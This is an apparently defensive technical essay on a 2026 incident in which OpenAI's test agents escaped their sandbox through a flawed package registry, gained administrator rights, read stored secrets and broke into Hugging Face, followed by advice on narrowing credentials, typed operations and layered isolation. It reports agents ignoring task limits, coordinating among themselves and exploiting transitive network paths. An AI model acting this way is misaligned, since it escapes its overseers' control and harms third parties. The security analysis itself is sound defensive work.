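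Two other premises would have been false even if the code had no flaws. The registry could reach far more of the internet than just the public registries, as agents showed when they later used it to open an unrelated project's bug-tracking page. The agents' credential also let them write files to the registry, although they only needed to download them. According to OpenAI, the agents wrote files without exploiting any vulnerability, and agents that the company meant to keep separate came to exchange messages through the registry.

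### From the first attempt to detection

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the registry, the first known case |
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the registry and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the registry |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the registry |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
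| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents causes an outage |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the registry |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the registry again |
| 9 July | An agent gets past OpenAI's network controls; by now agents are using a separate, previously unknown flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
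| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

The attempt on 8 May came from an agent in training that had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach, so it looked for another way to get them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, says instead that the agent was stuck on a cybersecurity test. If the technical report is right, an ordinary office task was enough to lead an agent to attack the registry.

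The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular vulnerability. The rebuilt registry went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it just under 47 hours later. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents were already misusing the registry, so it may have learned in training that the registry was a promising way out.

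The events of 9 July suggest that the registry, rather than the sandbox, was the real boundary. Two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out only by exploiting the registry. Breaking the sandbox was not enough, because the network controls still blocked every route except the one that OpenAI had left open for packages.

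Once outside, the agents looked for ExploitGym material on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents could keep going after thousands of failures because trying again took little effort. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but Modal's own platform was not affected.

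Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an alert about unusual use of the registry's credentials to its own agents. The following day it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

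By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from the registry's container to the host machine. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This break-in was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows why kernel security matters even when the intermediary fails first.

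### The four failures

| Failure | Where the fault lay | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|---|
| The registry made requests on a caller's behalf | Artifactory's code, and the registry's wide network access | A route to the internet |
| A token check accepted an invalid token | Artifactory's code | Administrator rights |
| A cache confused two names (CVE-2026-66384) | Artifactory's code | A way to store their own software under a trusted name |
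| Many workloads shared one credential | OpenAI's configuration | Write access that downloading packages didn't require |

The first failure made the registry a confused deputy. Registries normally fetch files from other servers, and the other server receives only a request from the registry. This kind of error is hard to eliminate because each package format can name sources in its own way.

The cache flaw resembles the errors in git, where one part of a program checked a name and another part read it differently. An agent put its own software in the cache under the name of a trusted component of the test. Any machine that later requested that component could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

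JFrog's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) rates the flaw only 5.3 and describes it as letting a logged-in user write data outside the intended part of the cache. The score is moderate partly because the attack is difficult and requires a login, but these agents had a login and were very persistent. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384*, CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 27 August. The listing was probably based on OpenAI's report, published a day earlier.

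No CVE covers the shared credential, because it was not a software flaw. It gave agents on unrelated tasks the same identity, which hindered OpenAI's aim of tracing activity to a particular model. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the registry and limited the kinds of request agents could make. These repairs were reasonable, but they addressed only the flaws OpenAI had already found, and the agents soon found another.

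### How many flaws JFrog fixed

Reports differ on whether JFrog fixed eight or nine vulnerabilities. JFrog's release notes list nine CVEs for Artifactory 7.161.15, released on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted the eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* gives both figures, nine fixed and eight credited to OpenAI.

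The count is higher by publication date, because INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists at least two Artifactory entries from the same day that are not among the nine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) concerns a check that verified who had issued a token but not what the token permitted, and *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) is another case of the registry making requests on a caller's behalf.

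Three of the nine were also errors of this last kind, each in a different package format. JFrog rated none of the nine as critical, but warned that several together could be critical on a server that accepts users without a login, which Artifactory does not do by default.

More fixes followed quickly:

| Release date | CVEs fixed | Notable entries |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 9 | Three cases of requests made for a caller |
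| 12 August | 21 | The cache flaw, CVE-2026-66384 |
| 25 August | 4 | Another case of requests made for a caller |
| 28 August | 1 | CVE-2026-82329, a critical flaw that could let someone bypass the login and become an administrator |

This brings the total to 35 flaws in less than five weeks. The agents did not use them all, since OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found during the later review. But many flaws remained to be found when OpenAI put the registry back into service on 6 July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) passes on reports that attackers elsewhere were exploiting CVE-2026-82329, which CISA listed on 2 September.

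Vulnerabilities have since become harder to count because JFrog now requires customers to log in to read its detailed release notes. Its public note for 26 October mentions several high-severity fixes, but JFrog is withholding their CVE numbers until a review is complete, to protect customers who have not yet upgraded.

### JFrog's and OpenAI's responses

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. JFrog had already updated its cloud service, and it told customers who run their own copy to upgrade. In an update on 5 August, it added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

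JFrog presumably counts from the July outage, because agents had been reaching the internet through the registry since 26 May. Even so, the example doesn't support the argument very well. The agents got out again about two days after the repair, so a system can be fully patched against known flaws and still fail. JFrog sells the software, and has an interest in drawing attention to how fast it fixes flaws rather than how many there were. Its other advice, to assume that "any accessible resource will be found and used", is more useful to an operator. Since 5 September, new versions of Artifactory have also blocked remote plugin installation by default, though an administrator can turn it on.

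OpenAI's response on 20 July went much further than its repair two weeks earlier. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. It required every workload in that research environment to run in a small virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. It cut the agents off from Artifactory, then removed the registry from the environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

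Removing the registry prevents agents from exploiting any flaws it still has, but they also lose a convenient way to install software. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its new controls would slow research. The company's later redesign leaves some intermediaries in place.

### Unknown flaws or a badly built sandbox

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the registry. Because nobody had reported the flaw, there was no fix to install. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

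An operator can expect a large program to have unknown flaws. Willison concluded from the incident that, without additional guardrails, the best models will find an exploit if there is one. If so, the fault lies at least partly with a design that a single flaw could defeat. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* (2026) makes this argument and claims there are systemic weaknesses in how the leading AI companies test their models' hacking abilities.

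Several facts support the criticism of the design. OpenAI chose to use a shared credential and to give the registry wide network access, and the Linux flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public. In a passage that Willison quotes, Hugging Face describes the registry as one of the agents' main permitted routes out. If the registry had been able to contact only a few public package sites, the same flaw would have given the agents much less access, though they might still have been able to send data to one of those sites or find another flaw there.

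OpenAI now largely accepts this. Its technical report says that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach shared services that offered an indirect route. The agents got out through unknown flaws, but a flaw in a package registry was enough because of this design.

### The missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet, which it shouldn't have been able to do. On 27 June, the day after agents became administrators of the registry, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the registry to move through the network, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as failures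 to act as well as to notice.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over the registry and run their own code on it. This was strong evidence that the registry did not enforce its limits and that the agents would look for ways around them. OpenAI fixed the known flaws and restarted the same kind of test with the same software. According to the company, the people leading the response did not yet know how extensively the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

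OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they should have. The post's stronger wording seems right for the June alert, because stopping the test then would probably have prevented the July break-in. It is less clearly right for the first signs in May, which only one team saw. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, so more evidence about who knew what may emerge.

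Better monitoring would have helped, but it might not have caught the agents before they escaped. OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents had reached the internet about three days before that breach, so the alert could still have come after their escape. OpenAI also improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so its estimate is more favorable than a true forecast would have been.

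### The models' behaviour and the lowered safeguards

This mattered only because the agents went beyond their task. They had been told to use only the specified vulnerability, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and estimated that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some others recognised the attack as wrong and declined to take part.

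About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. The behaviour was therefore not confined to one experimental model, although Sol was running without its usual protections.

Wijk and colleagues partly blame the test. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, which pushes a persistent agent to look for another way. OpenAI's figures support this explanation, since 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents probed more often as one training run went on.

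This inquiry is valuable because OpenAI did not pay for it and the investigators read the agents' reasoning. But it can't settle the dispute over cause, because the safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside its scope. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to analyse the records, and they warn that it made errors.

OpenAI had left safeguards out of the test, including the classifiers that block hacking, the instructions that customers' agents receive, and the second model that can review risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. Using the harness and prompt from its Codex product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI also found that the reviewing model would have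 flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked.

These results suggest that behaviour depends heavily on the harness and prompt, and that customers' agents are much less likely to act this way. But the experiments were preliminary, and the reduction to 1% is relative. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined. Seven might not have got as far, since the larger group divided up the work, but a single agent with administrator rights to a shared registry can change what every other agent receives.

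The lowered safeguards also can't explain how the trouble began, because the attempt on 8 May came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, not from a test of hacking ability. That attempt failed only because the attack it used on the registry didn't work.

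## Restricting what an intermediary accepts and may do

OpenAI could remove the package registry from its research environment, but most operators need git or a CI/CD system. They can still limit the input such a program accepts from an agent and the permissions it has when acting on that input. At OpenAI, a credential that allowed only downloads would have blocked the agents' first misuse of the registry.

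### Typed operations in place of a shell

A typed operation accepts a few values, each of a declared kind, and the connector builds the command itself, whereas a shell runs any text it receives as a program. An operation for reading a file's history might take a project from a fixed list, a commit hash of exactly 40 characters (0–9 and a–f) and a path. The hash can't begin with a hyphen, so it can't be treated as a command option, as server names, submodule addresses and branch names were in git and Gogs. The harness also has no free-form command to misclassify, as Codex did with PowerShell.

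The path is the weakest of the three values because it can lead out of the project, and Anthropic's git connector restricted such values too little. The connector should resolve the path, including any symbolic links, and confirm that the result is inside the project. Declaring a value as "text" gives little protection if the text ends up in a shell script or an SQL query.

The main drawback is that someone has to write, test and maintain each operation. The agent also cannot complete a task that needs an operation nobody foresaw.

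### The argument for simple formats

Many of the published flaws arose because two programs read the same data differently. Around 2011, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others began a line of research called language-theoretic security, or LangSec, that explains why such differences are so hard to remove. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and study how much computation it takes to recognise that language.

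Version numbers such as 2.4.1 form a regular language, which a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise. Recognising nested brackets also requires a stack, and the simpler formats that need one are called deterministic context-free languages. For both classes, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs, but no algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars. If the input is a program in a full programming language, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will finish running.

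Shell commands belong to that last group, so no harness can predict the effect of every possible command. At best, it can reject or ask about the commands it can't analyse. With a simple format, a developer can check that the connector and the program behind it accept the same inputs, but both must also interpret each input the same way. For example, when the same name appears twice in JSON, a common data format, different programs may keep different values.

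LangSec also recommends checking the whole input before any other code acts on it. Programs often scatter their checks through the code that processes the input, so an attacker's input has already changed something by the time a later check fails. The first check should include size limits, since enormous files and extremely long paths caused several of git's memory errors. A useful test for programs that both write and read a format is to write many unusual values, read them back and compare them with the originals. This would probably have found CVE-2025-48384, in which git dropped a character when reading back a path it had written.

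Strict checking rejects some harmless files, because real data is untidy. It also can't replace formats that everyone already uses, such as git's. A request to delete every customer record can be well formed, so an operator also has to limit what valid requests may do.

### Acting on what passed the check

Once a connector has checked a request, it should pass on the parsed values and discard the original text, because a later step that parses the text again may reach a different result. A check can also fail when something changes between the check and the action. For example, Git can copy a repository on the same machine by copying or linking its files directly, which is faster than a normal transfer. But another user may swap the files during the copy, and Git's developers concluded that their checks could not reliably catch this. They call copying another user's repository this way inherently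 unsafe.

Approvals of agents' commands have this weakness too. Hossen reports that standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code match only the text of a command, not the contents of any files, so a script can change completely while its approval remains valid. After a security advisory, another agent program began refusing to run scripts unless the approval covered one specific local file. That is stricter, but the script may still read other files. Running the script from a copy of the files that the checker has verified protects everything in the repository, but not packages or other material that the script downloads.

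Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, extends the idea to the whole path from an agent's work to a release. Each approval names an exact version of the software and of the rules that applied, and it expires. A program checks the approval again immediately before the merge, deployment or release. Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can prove. A property reported by a source counts only if an independent profile lists it among those the source can establish, so a test suite can't establish that a person gave approval, whatever its output contains. A passing result also can't cancel a failing one for the same claim.

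The drawback is repeated work, because a change to the code or the rules can make earlier evidence stale. Koch's tests show that the reference software follows its own rules in the scenarios tried, but they are not evidence that the method makes real releases safer.

### Git's protective settings

Git's website gives 28 September 2026 as the release date of version 2.56.0. Only some of git's documented protections are on by default in that version:

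| Protection | Default in Git 2.56 | Past problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check who owns a repository | On | Another user's configuration names a program to run | Errors in shared folders and containers |
| Refuse embedded bare repositories | Off | A clone contains a second repository with its own hooks | Disrupts people who work with bare repositories |
| Restrict transfer protocols | On | A submodule copies data from the user's own disk | Local submodules need an exception |
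| Leave hooks out of clones | On | A project's author supplies a program to run | Teams must install shared hooks another way |
| Check received objects | Off | Disguised .git folders and malicious .gitmodules files | Slower transfers, and some old projects fail |
| Ignore a project's settings that name programs | Only for a few settings | GitSpawn | Would break tools that projects configure |

The ownership check stops git from even parsing the configuration of a repository that someone else owns, according to Git (2022). Agents often trigger the resulting error because a container may run under a different account from the one that owns the project's files. An operator can silence the error by marking every folder as safe, but that turns off the protection.

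A bare repository has no working files, so the contents that normally sit in .git are at its top level. Servers usually store projects this way. A clone can contain a bare repository among its ordinary files, and git uses that repository's hooks and settings when a git command runs inside its folder. Schindelin (2026) points out in *safe.bareRepository* that this can happen without the user typing a git command, because many command prompts run git status in the background. A coding agent's harness does much the same.

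Git has had a setting against this since 2022, but the protection is off by default so that existing uses keep working. Choo explained at the time that one value of the setting gives no protection and the other is impractical for people who use bare repositories. Choo preferred to refuse only embedded bare repositories, but these can be hard to recognise. Schindelin's change makes the stricter value the default from Git 3.0, the next version that may break existing uses. Git's test files show that the change is already in the code but takes effect only in builds that enable the 3.0 behaviour. An operator whose agents don't need bare repositories can turn the protection on now, though it doesn't stop GitSpawn.

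Git allows the usual network protocols for transfers and blocks one that can run arbitrary programs. It allows most others, including copying from the local disk, only when the user asks for the transfer directly. Git restricts local copies because, as Blau explains in *transport*, a malicious project could name a path on the victim's disk as a submodule's source, and a recursive clone would then copy private files into a place where they might leak. An operator whose agent needs only one git server can go further and forbid every protocol except the one that server uses.

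Git can check the objects it receives for malformed data and known attacks, but it leaves these checks off by default. They also catch old defects that may be harmless. The checks protect servers better than clients. Bjarmason notes that git quarantines a push until the checks finish but does not quarantine fetches. Rejected objects may therefore remain on the client's disk after a failed fetch. The operator of a hosting server that accepts agents' pushes has good reason to turn the checks on.

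Disabling hooks also gives only partial protection. Git's *clone* describes a design in which hooks stay off until someone enables them, but git runs any enabled hook it finds, including one that an agent or a software flaw has put there. An operator can point git at an empty hooks folder, but this doesn't affect other settings that name programs for git to run.

Git has no single switch for those settings, but it has a category called protected configuration. Git reads settings in this category only from the user, the administrator or the command line, so a project can't supply them. When Git's *Documentation* first defined the category, it contained only one setting that names a program, which applies when Git sends data to another machine. It did not include the setting behind GitSpawn.

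The safest documented way to get work out of an agent's folder uses the command that answers clone and fetch requests. According to Git's documentation, this command, unlike most git commands, tries to avoid dangerous hooks and settings in the repository it reads. An operator who clones the folder should therefore turn off the shortcut that copies files directly, although this makes the transfer slower.

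### Git's move to Rust

In September 2025, Steinhardt announced in *BreakingChanges* that git would require Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, from version 3.0. Until then git can be built without Rust, and the developers have to keep a C version of anything they rewrite in Rust, which Steinhardt considered unsustainable. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Git 2.55 Released with Faster Performance, Smarter Hooks, and Expanded Rust Integration* that since Git 2.55, released in June 2026, the standard build has included Rust unless the person building it opts out.

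Very little of git is in Rust so far. *Git 2.55* (2026) lists some internal functions, such as one for storing whole numbers compactly, and a layer that translates between two kinds of commit hash. Most of the code that handles strangers' merges, patches and attribute files is still in C, so an operator shouldn't treat Git 2.56 as memory-safe.

Some users object to the requirement. Sergey Fedorov warned that it would break git on every system without Rust, in a message quoted by Funk (2025) in *Introduce Rust and announce that it will become mandatorty*. The project has said it may defer the requirement if the effect would be significant. Steinhardt cautiously estimated that Git 3.0 might appear in the second half of 2026, but DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* found no announced date as of September.

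### Narrower credentials

A valid credential can give its holder access to a system without determining which actions the holder should take there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. The simplest way to do this is to give each agent a separate identity for each task. Staff can then cut off one agent without stopping the rest. They can also see from the logs which agent did what, which was difficult with OpenAI's shared registry credential.

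Tokens that expire quickly limit the harm from theft, as they did in the tj-actions compromise, but they don't stop an agent from immediately misusing its own token. Long tasks also need renewals, which the service that issues the tokens should grant only while the task is open. That service becomes a trusted component, since anyone who controls it can create whatever access they want.

A hosting server changes a protected branch only under set conditions, such as a passing test and a reviewer's approval. If only the protected branch can use the release credentials, an agent gains little by editing a workflow on its own branch. The approval has to lapse when the code changes, which did not happen in GitLab's CVE-2023-4812. The main drawback is the time that reviewing takes. A team that receives hundreds of changes a day from agents may start approving them unread, and a malicious test or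 build script can still get through.

Pinning each pipeline component to a commit hash would have kept the malicious tj-actions code out, but someone then has to install security fixes deliberately. Pinning also relies on attackers being unable to create different code with the same hash. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git has protections against the known attacks, but its developers expect more attacks. Git 3.0 will use the stronger SHA-256 for new repositories, though DeployHQ reports that GitHub didn't yet support it in September 2026.

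An operator can give each kind of task its own database role, which the database enforces. *AI Agents Security*, a developer's blog post, argues more generally for changing what an agent can reach instead of trying to control the model's behavior. Someone has to update the roles whenever the tables or tasks change, which is probably why logins with broad access are so common.

### The Agents Rule of Two

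On 31 October 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a rule for deciding which powers an agent may hold at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes input that may come from an untrustworthy source.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
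- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check.

The rule has two acknowledged sources. The first is Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns stolen data. Meta's version also covers an attacker who wants to delete records, because its property C includes changing things. The second is a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, against writing code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe language such as C, and high privilege. This older rule concerns ordinary software, so it applies directly to intermediaries. For example, a git client that clones a stranger's project under an account with production credentials has all three properties.

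Meta's examples include a fast internal coding agent with properties B and C. It can change production systems, so Meta would filter everything it reads by author and have people review material that the filter wrongly blocked. An agent may also change properties during a session. It could begin by reading the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems.

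mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on a security blog, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still presented prompt injection as fixable. Evoke Security (2025) thought it a good start but not enough. Removing a property makes the agent less useful, and asking a person to approve its actions moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta also acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

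According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram that accompanied the rule labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is a stronger claim than Meta makes in the text. An agent with properties A and C but no access to private data could still publish an attacker's text. In the text, Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection, and as a supplement to giving each program the least privilege it needs. The rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

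Those omissions matter for containment. The Replit agent had only properties B and C, which the rule allows, and it deleted a production database with no attacker involved. The agents that attacked OpenAI's registry weren't following an outsider's text either. The rule can also miss links between sessions, such as the shared build cache in the Cline attack. An operator has to count the properties of everything the agent can influence, including the jobs that later use its files.

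### "Publish this fix" through two interfaces

Suppose an agent has fixed a company's invoicing program, the tests have passed, and a developer has approved the change. The developer tells the agent to publish it to the company's package registry.

In the first arrangement, the agent has a shell and a token that every automated job shares. The token can upload and delete packages for all projects. The agent builds the program in its own folder and writes an upload command, which the harness checks as well as it can.

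In the second, the agent has one publishing operation that takes a project, a commit hash and a version number:

1. The connector checks the form of all three values and rejects anything extra.
2. It confirms with the git server that the commit is on the protected branch and that its approval is still valid.
3. A clean machine fetches that commit and builds it, without any access to the registry token.
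4. A separate job obtains a token for this task, which permits one upload of this version and expires after ten minutes.
5. The job checks the approval once more, uploads the package and records the agent, the task and the commit.

| Event | Shell and shared token | Narrow operation and task token |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction names another project | The agent can publish to that project | The task's token doesn't cover it, so the upload fails |
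| The agent changes a file after the approval | The changed file can go out | The build uses the approved commit |
| Someone steals the token | Every project is at risk until staff replace it | The thief has minutes and can upload one version of one package |
| Staff investigate a bad release | The log shows a shared account | The log shows the agent, task and commit |
| The reviewer missed a backdoor in the fix | The backdoor goes out | The backdoor goes out |

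The second arrangement still depends on several programs:

| Component | What it must get right |
|---|---|
| Connector | Interpret the values exactly as the later steps do, and hold no broader credential of its own |
| Git server | Supply the commit that matches the hash, and cancel the approval if the code changes |
| CI/CD system | Keep the build's code away from the upload job, and share no cache with the agent's other jobs |
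| Token service | Issue a token only for an open task and only for that task's project |
| Registry | Check what a token permits as well as who issued it, and never overwrite a published version |

Koch distinguishes between permission to act, the action itself and its observed result, because a timeout can leave the result unknown. If the connector then tries again, the registry must not let the second attempt replace the first package with a different one.

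An operator without time to build all of this could start by limiting the token to one project and ten minutes, which improves two of the five rows even if the agent keeps its shell. Ensuring that the uploaded package matches the approved commit still requires the separate build.

### Complex code behind a narrow interface

The publishing operation accepts only three short values, but carrying it out involves git, a compiler, a package manager and the registry. The commit that the hash identifies can also contain thousands of files that the agent wrote. A typed operation restricts the request but hardly restricts what the commit contains, so it doesn't reduce the danger from a flaw in how git reads a submodule's path.

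The amount of code an agent's input can reach is a better measure of how narrow an interface is than the number of operations it offers. The command that answers git's clone and fetch requests does a single job, but git's developers still warn that it has a large attack surface. OpenAI's agents needed the registry only for downloads, and they escaped through the function that fetches files from elsewhere. An operator can reduce the amount of reachable code by refusing submodules, switching off unused package formats and leaving optional database languages uninstalled.

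Developers face pressure to loosen these restrictions to keep agents useful. When an agent needs a query nobody prepared, a developer adds an operation that takes a free-form filter, and later one that takes any query. Each addition is reasonable alone, but together they give the agent the freedom of a shell. Git's developers have faced similar pressure over defaults. They withdrew a ban on hooks during clones because it broke a popular extension, and the option to refuse embedded bare repositories is still off by default more than four years after they introduced it.

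Meta expects that some of the uses people most want won't fit its rule, such as background agents, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other AI agents could give the approvals instead, which would replace a fixed limit with a model's judgement.

An operator can slow the growth of an interface by logging the requests it rejects and adding an operation only when the same legitimate need keeps coming up. For a one-off need, a person can handle the request, or the operator can grant a temporary permission that expires when the task ends. Each new operation also changes the list of permitted actions in the safety case, so someone should have to revise the safety case before the agent can use the operation.

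## Limiting the damage when an intermediary is compromised

Typed operations and short-lived tokens make an intermediary harder to misuse, but a program as large as git or a package registry probably still has undiscovered flaws. An operator can therefore plan for an agent taking over the intermediary. What the agent gains would depend mostly on the operator's earlier choices, such as where the intermediary can connect and which credentials it stores.

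### What the agent gains

An agent that runs its own code on an intermediary can use everything the intermediary has:

| What the intermediary has | What the agent can do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Reach other servers, perhaps the internet | Firewall rules that a different machine enforces |
| Stored credentials | Log in elsewhere as the intermediary | Keeping credentials in a separate program, and making them narrow and short-lived |
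| The trust of other machines | Send them altered packages or code | Each machine compares what it receives with a known hash |
| Other users' data | Read or change it | A separate copy of the intermediary for each group of agents |

Network access is easy to underestimate because it is transitive. If a sandbox can reach a registry and the registry can reach the internet, the sandbox is indirectly connected to the internet, with only the registry's code between them.

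An operator can look for such connections by drawing a map, with an arrow from one program to another wherever the first can send requests to the second or holds a credential for it. If a path of arrows leads from the agent to a program, the agent could reach that program. The number of other programs it would have to take over on the way is a rough measure of how well that program is protected.

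In the earlier example of the invoicing company, the agent can reach the internet by taking over one program, the registry. Suppose the company adds a gateway that lets the registry contact two public package sites and nothing else. The agent now has to take over both the registry and the gateway. A year later, someone installs a program that collects performance figures from the sandboxes and sends them to an outside monitoring service. Nobody thinks of this program as a way out, but the agent can now reach the internet by taking over that program alone.

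The count can make the system look safer than it is. If a pipeline deploys whatever the agent pushes, the agent can reach the production servers without taking over anything. Two programs that share a flaw may also fail together, as in the common-cause failure in the worked example.

### OpenAI's redesigned research environment

After its agents escaped through the package registry in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says in its August post that it soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environment first. On 18 August, many workloads involving Astra, the model with possibly critical hacking abilities, were still paused.

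The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. On the map, removing a service deletes every path through it, while reducing privileges deletes some of the arrows but leaves the service in place.

In October OpenAI published more of the design. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, describes these layers, from the inside out:

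1. The agent's code runs in a restricted container, which exposes only the files and processes that the task needs.
2. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that breaks out of the container does not yet control the physical server.
3. Firewalls around the server limit where it can connect.
4. Identity and access rules determine which cloud services anything on the server may use.

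The two outer layers are there in case an agent takes over the whole server. They can help only if something other than the server enforces them, since an agent in control of the server could switch off the server's firewall. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI had similarly concluded that security controls must be independent of one another.

OpenAI also changed what agents can reach. It saved and indexed a large amount of real web content, and its models now search and browse these copies during training instead of the live internet. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this restriction will stay until OpenAI has better safeguards. On 9 October, Anthropic similarly cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

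Serving saved pages addresses transitive access. A server that fetches pages on request needs an internet connection, which an agent could use after taking over the server, but a server that only hands out stored pages doesn't need one. The program that collects the pages can run elsewhere and take no requests from agents.

The environment is still not completely sealed. A user on the discussion site Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't simply unplug the network cable. According to APPSO, OpenAI says it still needs some outside connections to collect performance figures, keep logs and manage logins. The services that handle these tasks are also intermediaries. They do less than a package registry, but they accept data from the research environment and have connections that the agents lack.

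OpenAI tested the outer layers separately. It built a copy of the environment and gave agents full control of the host server, as if the sandbox had already failed and the monitoring had missed it. It also gave them source code, configuration files and documentation. This much help seems justified, because the purpose was to find out what the outer layers could stop on their own. When one Hacker News user complained that OpenAI had supplied all the tools and then pretended to be surprised by the result, another replied that a test of defences should favour the attacker. But because the agents started with control of the host, the results don't measure how often an agent would gain it by itself.

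These and other tests revealed further gaps, as did an incident in September, when a model in training gained limited outside contact. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems. It also sent patches to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects that other companies use to isolate code. Constantin reports that the agents found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but that the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

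EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI had also widened its monitoring to cover every internal use of its models that involves tools.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Most companies can't rebuild their infrastructure this way and depend on what their suppliers offer. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a task in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out in GitHub Actions. In an ordinary workflow, all the programs on the runner share the same access, so an agent could read credentials intended for other steps. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains how the company separated these programs. GitHub assumed that the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse even its legitimate communication channels.

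1. A compiler turns the team's description into a workflow with explicit limits on permissions, network access and output.
2. The runner starts the agent in its own container. The agent can read many of the runner's files, including compilers and other tools, but GitHub hides selected folders and restricts where the agent can write.
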